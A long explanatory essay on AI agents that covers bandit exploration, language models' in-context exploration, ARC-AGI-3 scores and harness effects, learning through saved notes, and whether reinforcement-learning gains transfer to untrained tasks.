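The simplest version of this problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Suppose that machine A pays one point on 40% of pulls and machine B on 60%, and that a player who knows neither figure has 100 pulls. Regret measures what this ignorance costs. It is the expected winnings from always pulling the best machine, minus the expected winnings from the player's own choices:

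$$R(T) = T\mu^{*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of pulls, $\mu^{*}$ is the payout rate of the best machine, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the rate of the machine the player chooses on pull $t$. Each pull of A adds 0.2 to the regret. A player who chooses at random pulls A about 50 times, which gives a regret of about 10.

A greedy player tries each machine once and then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that A pays on its first pull and B doesn't. B's average is then zero and A's stays above zero, so the player keeps pulling A and ends with a regret of 19.8. A player who pulls each machine ten times and then commits to the one that paid more often has an expected regret of about 5. The ten pulls of A add 2, and the 19% chance of committing to the wrong machine adds about 3.

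Standard bandit algorithms never quite give up on a machine. One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), pulls the machine with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the machine's average payout so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. If A has paid 4 times in 10 pulls and B has failed on its only one, A scores 0.4 + 0.69 = 1.09 and B scores 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so B gets another try. AlphaGo's search gave seldom-tried moves a similar bonus.

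### Early language models gave up too soon

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on bandit problems. The prompt described several buttons, listed the results so far and asked for the next choice. In the harder version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it, much like a greedy player after early bad luck. Other setups failed because the models spread their choices almost evenly across the buttons until the end.

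Only one of the tested setups explored well. In that setup, GPT-4 got a hint to explore, reasoned in writing before each choice, and received a running summary of each button's results, computed by an outside program. The need for a summary suggests that part of the trouble was keeping track of past results.

Harris and Slivkins tested exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025). Language models were often worse than simple statistical methods at picking the best option from past results. They were more useful for exploring when there were too many options to try them all, because they could suggest sensible candidates, which seems to be their main advantage as explorers.

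Longer reasoning probably helps models explore. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most did worse than human players, but the reasoning model o1 did better.

Training helps too. In *EVOLvE* (2024), Nie, Su and colleagues trained models to imitate a good bandit algorithm, and smaller models then explored better than larger models that hadn't had this training. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, including Wordle and twenty questions, to teach the model to gather information in general. These results all concern models from 2025 or earlier.

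### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In versions 1 and 2, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Version 2, from March 2025, requires more steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. Both versions give the player all the evidence, so they don't test exploration. Leading models have also probably trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The foundation's evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. By December 2026 the best contest entry solved 91.25% of the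 private version 2 puzzles, up from 24% a year earlier, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to try these actions, watch what changes, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 harder ones private. Their rules overlap little with those of the public games.

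The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first encounter with the game. If that number is $h$ and the agent needs $a$ actions, the level score in the official scorer, which *VISTA* (2026) writes out, is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the median person finishes a level in 20 actions, an agent that needs 25 scores 64%, and one that needs 40 scores 25%. Official runs stop at five times the human number, here 100 actions, where the score would be 4%. Blind trial and error scores close to zero because the ratio of human actions to agent actions is squared. Each level is weighted by its number, and an unfinished level scores zero. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first three at human speed gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.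 If it needs twice as many actions as people do on those levels, it gets 10%.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some ordinary people can solve each game on their first try, not that a typical person solves them all. It kept a game only if at least two of ten testers completed every level. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

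### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

At launch, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%. An earlier preview contest had already shown how far blind search could get. Its winner, a small network that learned which actions change the screen, reached 12.58% on three hidden games. Language models then improved very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's Standard harness | Harness with the provider's context management |
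|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The score in that title is for Opus 5 running in the company's own harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores, and Faisal reports the December ones.

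Astra's method was close to what the test's designers had hoped for. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and its next planned moves in a compact notation of its own. When it could run code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with moving guards, it wrote programs to find routes, model combat and the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. In the provider's harness, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

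ARC Prize measures this efficiency only in actions, not reasoning or tool calls, so an agent can rehearse a plan many times without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

### Why one model has two scores

The Standard harness is deliberately minimal. It offers no tools and leaves the model to decide what to write in the visible notes it carries from turn to turn. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, did so badly with this harness. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.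 When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the overflow instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both its Standard harness and its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the reasoning between requests and summarises long records, as OpenAI's own products do. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best adapter score, 99.9%, came at a lower reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

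In the Standard results, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", which supports OpenAI's explanation. The harness carries forward a model's visible replies but not its private reasoning, and a model set to "none" may do more of its thinking in the replies. ARC Prize offers no explanation, and the pattern could have other causes.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. But the headline overstates the harness's role. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%, so most of that difference must come from the model.

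The adapter also differs from a harness designed for particular games because it contains no strategies for the games, and it helped Astra on nearly all of them. The launch report *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that a team at Duke University built around three of the public games before launch. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

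OpenAI and ARC Prize still disagree about what a fair test should include. OpenAI argues that developers should test models with the settings they will use in practice, and human players do remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with the visible notes it chooses to keep, and that only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It now reports both the Standard and adapter scores. The adapter score is the better guide for someone choosing an agent to do a job, because the agent will run with such settings. The Standard score is a narrower test of whether a model can judge what it will need to remember.

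ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end. They are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a player needs to see that result only once. In a bandit, one result is weak evidence, so the player has to keep sampling. An agent could therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-3 and still drop a good product after one bad week, as the greedy player would.

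Outsiders also can't rule out that developers trained their models on similar games, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. The private games' unfamiliar rules reduce this concern but don't remove it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Notes or new weights?

What Astra learns about a game stays in its context, so it disappears when the game ends unless someone saves it. A system can keep what it has learned either by writing notes that it reads later or by changing its parameters (also called weights).

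Notes are quick to make, and people can read and correct them. They can work very well with a strong model, as Opus 5.5's gains from practice on simulated robot tasks showed. But notes take up room in the context, and a model can misread them or write them badly.

Changing the weights avoids the limit on context and can build skills that are hard to put into words. Entrants in the ARC contests did this with test-time training, which briefly trains the model on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The technique reached 53.5% on the private version 1 puzzles in the 2024 contest, and the winning team in 2025 used it to reach 24% on version 2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

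Training the model further is much less convenient for a company that serves millions of people, because the company would have to store a separate set of weight changes for each user. New training can also damage old skills, and most everyday tasks don't come with a correct answer to train on. Saved notes are therefore the simpler way for a deployed agent to learn, so it matters how well models write and use them.

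### Connect the Dots

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little reason to keep good notes, because each task starts afresh and has its own reward. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained models on sequences of tasks that share an environment. After each task, the model writes a short hint about what it has learned, and the harness adds the hint to the prompt for the next task.

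The reward needed some care, since a hint has almost no value until a later task. If a sequence has $N$ tasks with rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$, the return for the attempt at task $i$ is the average of its own reward and all later ones:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{N - i}\sum_{j=i}^{N-1} r_j$$

Suppose one run fails its first task but discovers how the environment works and then solves the other three. The return for its first attempt is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Another run solves the first task by luck, learns nothing and fails the rest, so the return for its first attempt is 0.25. Training therefore favours the failed attempt that gathered useful information. A hint earns only a small reward for correct formatting, so most of its return comes from the tasks that follow. As in GRPO, the team compares each return with the average at the same point in other runs of the same sequence. Giving the whole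 sequence a single total reward didn't work in early experiments.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a variant of the game FrozenLake. The player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. Each new environment randomly assigns four buttons, A, B, C and D, to the four directions, giving 24 possible assignments. Even a perfect player can't always win the first game. If there are holes on three sides of the starting square, the first move fails 75% of the time. A player who has worked out what each button does can write it down and needn't guess again.

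| Success rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First task in a new environment | 18% | 45% |
| Fourth task in the same environment | 28% | 76% |

Experience from the first three tasks improved the model's performance by 10 percentage points before training and by 31 points afterwards. The trained model also did well on larger maps and on sequences of eight tasks.

Training only on this game also improved the model's scores in two quite different environments, a game of combining elements according to hidden recipes and a simulated computer terminal. On sequences of different terminal tasks, however, the model did no better on later tasks than on early ones, so it wasn't learning across them. Chen and colleagues think this is because those tasks had little to do with one another. They suspect the training taught the model to use information better within a single task,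 but say the cause needs further investigation.

The team then trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on three harder problems: discovering the equation behind a set of measurements, controlling a system with unknown parameters, and finding low-penalty routes across a grid with hidden penalties. Before training, the model did worse on later route-finding tasks than on the first, so its own hints and the penalties it had uncovered were making its results worse. After training, it scored higher on later tasks. It clearly beat the newer Qwen3.8-27B and nearly matched Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the comparison.

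That comparison somewhat favours the trained model, which had practised on the same three kinds of problem while the others had not. The team also switched off extended reasoning in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and set Qwen3.8-Max to low effort. The result shows that a company can train a model to learn from experience in environments of a known kind. Chen and colleagues leave open whether practice on games and simulations would also teach a personal assistant to learn its user's habits, or help a coding agent look after one project for months.

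## Do gains from reinforcement learning carry over to untrained tasks?

Chen and colleagues trained a model on one small game, and it also got better at a recipe game and at terminal tasks. Whether this happens in general matters to agent developers because they can make training environments for only some kinds of work. If skill spreads to neighbouring tasks, a limited number of environments may prepare an agent for many jobs, but otherwise a company needs new environments for every job it wants an agent to do.

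Whether gains from reinforcement learning (RL) carry over to untrained tasks depends partly on whether RL teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally.

### Measuring what a model can solve at all

To separate these possibilities, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, and Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then for that problem

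$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

and a benchmark's Pass@N is the average over its problems. With $p = 0.001$, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ = 64%. Pass@1024 therefore credits a model with solutions that it finds only very rarely.

RL can raise Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024 at the same time. Take an invented benchmark with two problems:

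| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Pass@1 | 25% | 45% |
| Pass@1024 | 94% | 55% |

The trained model is better when a user asks only once, but the untrained model is better when the user can run 1,024 attempts and has a program to pick out the right answer.

Guessing also raises scores when N is large. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a $p$ of 0.001 on every problem and score about 64% on Pass@1024. Models don't guess uniformly, but some of their rare successes are probably lucky. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison between models.

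### Evidence in both directions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, across several model families and RL algorithms. The trained models did better when each model had few attempts, but the base models did better when each had many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. The team concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, added new patterns of reasoning.

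In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for unusually long, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. They reported that it solved a wider range of problems than its base model, with the largest gains where the base model had solved very little.

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at 512 problems, or about 1.6 million attempts. Most often, Pass@1 rose and Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics.

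The pattern was different on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to matching targets. Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%, although its RL training contained only mathematics. If the base model had had a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 1,024 attempts. It solved only 34.0%, so it had almost no chance on most of them, and RL made some of those solvable within 1,024 attempts.

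The direction of the change also depended on details that a developer might not expect to matter. On BoxNet, the share of problems Gemma solved within 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024) rose even though the share it solved in a single attempt (Pass@1) fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in its coverage (the share of problems it solves within many attempts) on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. Studies that tested one model on one subject could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions.

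### A shift among strategies

To see how RL had changed Qwen's solutions, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label the strategy behind each one, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before RL and 16 after it. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one coding question, the task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. The base model's 16 answers used three strategies, while the trained model's 16 answers all used the same one of those three, which relies on binary search.

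However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that the base model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that this is new ability, since a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in them.

The team's explanation treats a solution as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. RL makes the strategies that worked on training problems more likely, and the preference spreads to new problems that the network represents in a similar way. In the limiting case that the team analyses, the model keeps only the set $S$ of strategies that training supported most strongly for problems like the new one, in the same proportions as before. With $M$ for the set of strategies that work on the new problem, and $\pi_0$ for the base model's probabilities, the chance that the trained model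 picks a working strategy is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose that, on a new problem, the base model tries brute force 70% of the time, algebra 25% and binary search 5%, and that training eliminates brute force but keeps the other two in the same ratio. If only binary search works on this problem, the model's chance of choosing a working method rises from 5% to 17% (5/30). If only brute force works, that chance falls from 70% to zero.

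The same process can therefore help on one task and hurt on another, and can widen or narrow coverage, without adding any new strategy. But the proof assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it can't rule out that RL sometimes adds one. It also relies on simplifications, such as assuming that internal representations of problems don't change during training.

### When the pretraining data are known

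Outsiders rarely know what data a base model was pretrained on, so they can't tell whether a skill that appears after RL is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

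Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The team then ran RL on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty:

- **Within the pretraining range.** On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised Pass@1 but never Pass@128, whichever range it used for training. This matches what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics and code.
- **Beyond it.** On problems with 11 to 20 operations, Pass@128 consistently rose after RL on problems with 11 to 14. The base model seldom solved problems of that length but did not always fail, so the training had some successes to reinforce. The gain was as large as 42 points.

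This result is the clearest evidence that RL can extend what a model can do, because the pretraining data contained nothing longer than 10 operations. But the extension was modest, since the models already knew every operation and RL taught them to chain more of them correctly.

The experiment also helps to explain why Yue and Liu disagreed. A good base model already solves many mathematics and coding problems if it has enough attempts, because web text covers these subjects heavily. RL has more room to improve performance on some logic puzzles, which web text covers much less. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to train on problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and to update the selection as the model improves.

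Adding a stage between pretraining and RL, often called mid-training, also helped. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on problems close to those that RL will use. For the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL scored 10.8 points higher than RL alone on the hardest problems.

### From one subject to another

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models that various teams had trained with RL, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against the models they started from. The 16 tests covered mathematics, code and subjects that depend on specialist knowledge, including medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

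Individual models varied widely around these averages. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.1 points in its own subject and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter model in the same series gained about 25 points in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subject. The models also differed in training method, data and starting point, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

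For a controlled test, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 40,000 problems each, one copy per subject group:

| Trained on | Effect in its own subject | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better | Better at code, worse at knowledge-heavy subjects |
| Code | Better | Worse at knowledge-heavy subjects |
| Knowledge-heavy subjects | Worse | Better at mathematics, about the same at code |

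They attribute the pattern to the form of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both consist of exact steps in a fixed order, so practice at one helps with the other. Medical and legal questions share much less, which may be why training on a mixture of specialist subjects didn't help even with those subjects. The gap between trained and untrained subjects widened during training, then levelled off.

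Some results in the study probably reflect how models format their answers more than what they know. One model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe medical questions on which random guessing would score about 33%. Either the model hardly ever answered in the expected form or the grading missed most of its answers, so a change in this score is weak evidence about medical reasoning.

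The effect also depends on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama 3.2 3B, scores in the other subjects rose by 1.41 points, whereas they had fallen by 1.81 with the original model. Cheng and colleagues found that after training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many other subjects.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much pretraining on a subject a model needs before RL can build on it. They used word problems with different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in a second. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the skill did not carry over to it, even after RL. At 1%, the models learned to solve even its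 20-operation problems.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Developers can also teach reasoning by SFT, giving the model worked solutions to imitate. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics alone, some by SFT and some by RL. Gains from RL carried over more broadly to other subjects, while models trained by SFT often lost general skills.

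Cheng and colleagues used the same collection of mathematics problems and got a less clear-cut result. Their SFT models learned to imitate 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model got worse on every test outside mathematics. The Qwen model got worse on many but improved on some tests of knowledge or planning, and it beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

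Their account of strategies suggests why. RL strengthens every strategy that gets a right answer, and because the model writes its own attempts, it starts from strategies it already uses. SFT strengthens only the strategy in the demonstration. Demonstrations from a larger Qwen model suit a smaller Qwen fairly well, but they can push a Gemma model away from strategies it relied on for other tasks.

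RL's advantage also appears on longer versions of a task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on operations such as inserting items into a list or a search tree. These tasks follow exact algorithms, so a program could write perfect step-by-step solutions for the SFT model to copy. The SFT model did well on lengths like those in training but deteriorated sharply on longer ones, while the RL model held up better.

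*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that when models were trained on questions about probabilities in networks of causes and effects, RL generalised better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only for certain combinations of model size and training question. RL's success also depended on how well the model could reason before training.

### Practising parts or practising the whole

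Automatic checks are easier to write for small skills than for long tasks, so developers might hope to train the parts separately and let the model combine them. He et al. tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and, in some experiments, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two other families. One version practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. Another practised sequences, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the same list, deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both trained with GRPO for the same number of steps, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

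Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. The difference grew when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, and was largest when the model had to work out several branches and then merge their results. On those merging tasks, both versions of the model were nearly perfect at the single operations, but the one trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task.

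Part of the explanation is that errors build up over a sequence. If a model gets single operations wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, He and colleagues show that its chance of failing a sequence of $T$ operations is at most

$$C_T\,\varepsilon$$

where $C_T$ measures how poorly the single-operation practice covers the situations that arise in a sequence. It is at least $T$. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the best guarantee is that the model fails no more than 30% of the time. If sequences produce some situation ten times as often as the practice did, the bound reaches 300%, which guarantees nothing.

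Practising sequences also led to only modest gains on tasks that required unfamiliar skills. These tasks involved points in several dimensions or described a tree of clinic appointments in ordinary language.

In a small test of tool use, training a model on requests that needed several function calls also prepared it for requests that needed only one, but training on single-call requests did not prepare it well for the longer ones. This favours rewarding agents for whole jobs, like the repair of the accounting program, over training them on individual tool calls. The evidence is preliminary because the test used only one model, with 4 billion parameters.

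### From one environment to another

An agent that moves to a new environment meets different commands and different kinds of feedback as well as new problems. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with GRPO in one text environment at a time and tested them in five. In WebShop the agent buys products from an online shop, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, and in TextCraft it crafts items as in the game Minecraft. ALFWorld consists of household chores, and BabyAI of instructions to follow in a grid world. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the environment it trained in marked in bold:

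| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. A 3-billion-parameter version gained 51 points where it trained and 3.3 elsewhere. Transfer to harder tasks within one environment was far stronger. After training on only the easier WebShop tasks, the larger model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

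The small average gain combines improvements on some untrained tasks with losses on others. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one picked out the important details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two thirds. BabyAI lists the allowed actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list, which WebShop doesn't provide. Transfer to ALFWorld was difficult, perhaps because it answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

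The types of mistake changed too. In WebShop, inconsistent memory of what had happened caused 4.3% of failures among agents trained there, but 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. These figures rely on GPT-5-mini's classification of the errors.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports broader transfer, but in a different skill, predicting an environment's replies. In one experiment, the Qwen team started from a 35-billion-parameter model with no earlier training as a simulator and ran RL on terminal sessions alone. The model's quality score for terminal predictions rose from 32.8 to 47.0 out of 100. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points for software projects, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for tools connected through MCP.

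The Qwen team takes this as a sign that the model learned general facts about how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very early for the model to have learned much about web search from a terminal. It may instead have learned what a good simulated reply looks like. A language-model judge supplied most of the training reward, using much the same criteria as the benchmark, so some of the shared gain could also come from learning what the judge scores highly.

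None of these scores measures whether an agent completes its tasks, so the gains of 5 to 12 points aren't comparable with Xi's 3. A second experiment is closer. The Qwen team trained the same 35-billion-parameter starting model to predict environments' replies, one step at a time, and then tested it as an agent without any further training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
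| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling functions correctly) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

These gains are larger than most of Xi's, and the model never called a tool during this training. The Qwen team classes the last three tests as outside the training domains. That is doubtful for BFCL, because the simulator's MCP data consist of replies to structured tool calls, which are much like function calls.

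One example from the transcripts shows how the training might help. An agent setting up a mailing list kept getting an "unknown recipient" error from the mail server. Before training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would look up the delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After training, it predicted the order correctly and added the missing address to the right table. Across Terminal-Bench attempts, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

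*Qwen-AgentWorld* compared the trained model only with its own starting point, not with a model given the same amount of some other RL, so the results don't show that predicting environments is especially good preparation. It does cite outside support from Shrivastava and colleagues, whose agents roughly doubled their score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when they also learned to predict the terminal's output.

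### Why the results differ

The evidence within each study doesn't support model size as the explanation, even though the Qwen team's model is five to twelve times larger than Xi's. Xi's 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models gained the same amount in new environments, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the subject they were trained on but did not transfer better. The causal-reasoning study suggests that what a model can already do may matter more than its size.

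Breadth of training is a stronger explanation. Xi's agents trained in one environment, whereas the Qwen team's simulator data covered seven kinds of environment. Xi and colleagues also trained agents in WebShop and then in one other environment, which raised TextCraft scores by 10 to 16 points, compared with 7 points after WebShop alone. But agents can also pick up habits in a second environment that lower their scores elsewhere. An agent trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0 on WebShop, down from 38.3 after TextCraft alone.

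Training a model in new environments needn't erase its earlier skills. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft kept almost the same WebShop score, 86.3, and did slightly better in TextCraft than a model trained only there. Training in all five environments one after another gave results close to training on a mixture of them. A developer can therefore train one model for many environments, even if training in each does little to improve results in environments the model has not trained in.

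Similar interfaces explain several individual results. A well-chosen search query helps in both SearchQA and WebShop. Terminals, software projects and MCP tools all take short text commands and return structured text, so they resemble one another far more than BabyAI resembles WebShop.

Overlap with pretraining probably contributes as well. Public text is full of shell sessions, code and error messages, and the Qwen team's starting model had already gone through further pretraining and general fine-tuning. Zhang's experiment suggests that RL needs only a little earlier exposure, but models may not have seen even that much of ALFWorld's peculiar commands. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on agents.

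Nearly all of these studies used open models with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters, and most trained them on one subject or environment at a time. The 35-billion-parameter results come from the model's own developer. Leading companies train much larger models in many environments at once, and they don't publish which kinds of work they left out. A model trained that broadly could do well on most jobs because few of them are far from its training, even if its skills spread no further than those of Xi's agents. To find out whether its skills spread further, a company would have to train a model with RL on every kind of work except one, and report its scores on that kind before and after.

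## How much work can agents finish without help?

Transfer studies test generality but show little about autonomy. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how large a job an agent can finish alone, and in spring 2026 it reached at least 16 hours of skilled human work. But when OpenAI and Google began publishing how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers, the results suggested that agents could finish only much shorter jobs.

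### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR measured tasks by how long they took people with relevant expertise, because that time predicts well whether an agent will succeed. Agents attempted the same tasks, mostly in software, and a program checked each result. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours.

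For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which here falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as tasks get longer:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \log_2 (t/h)}}$$

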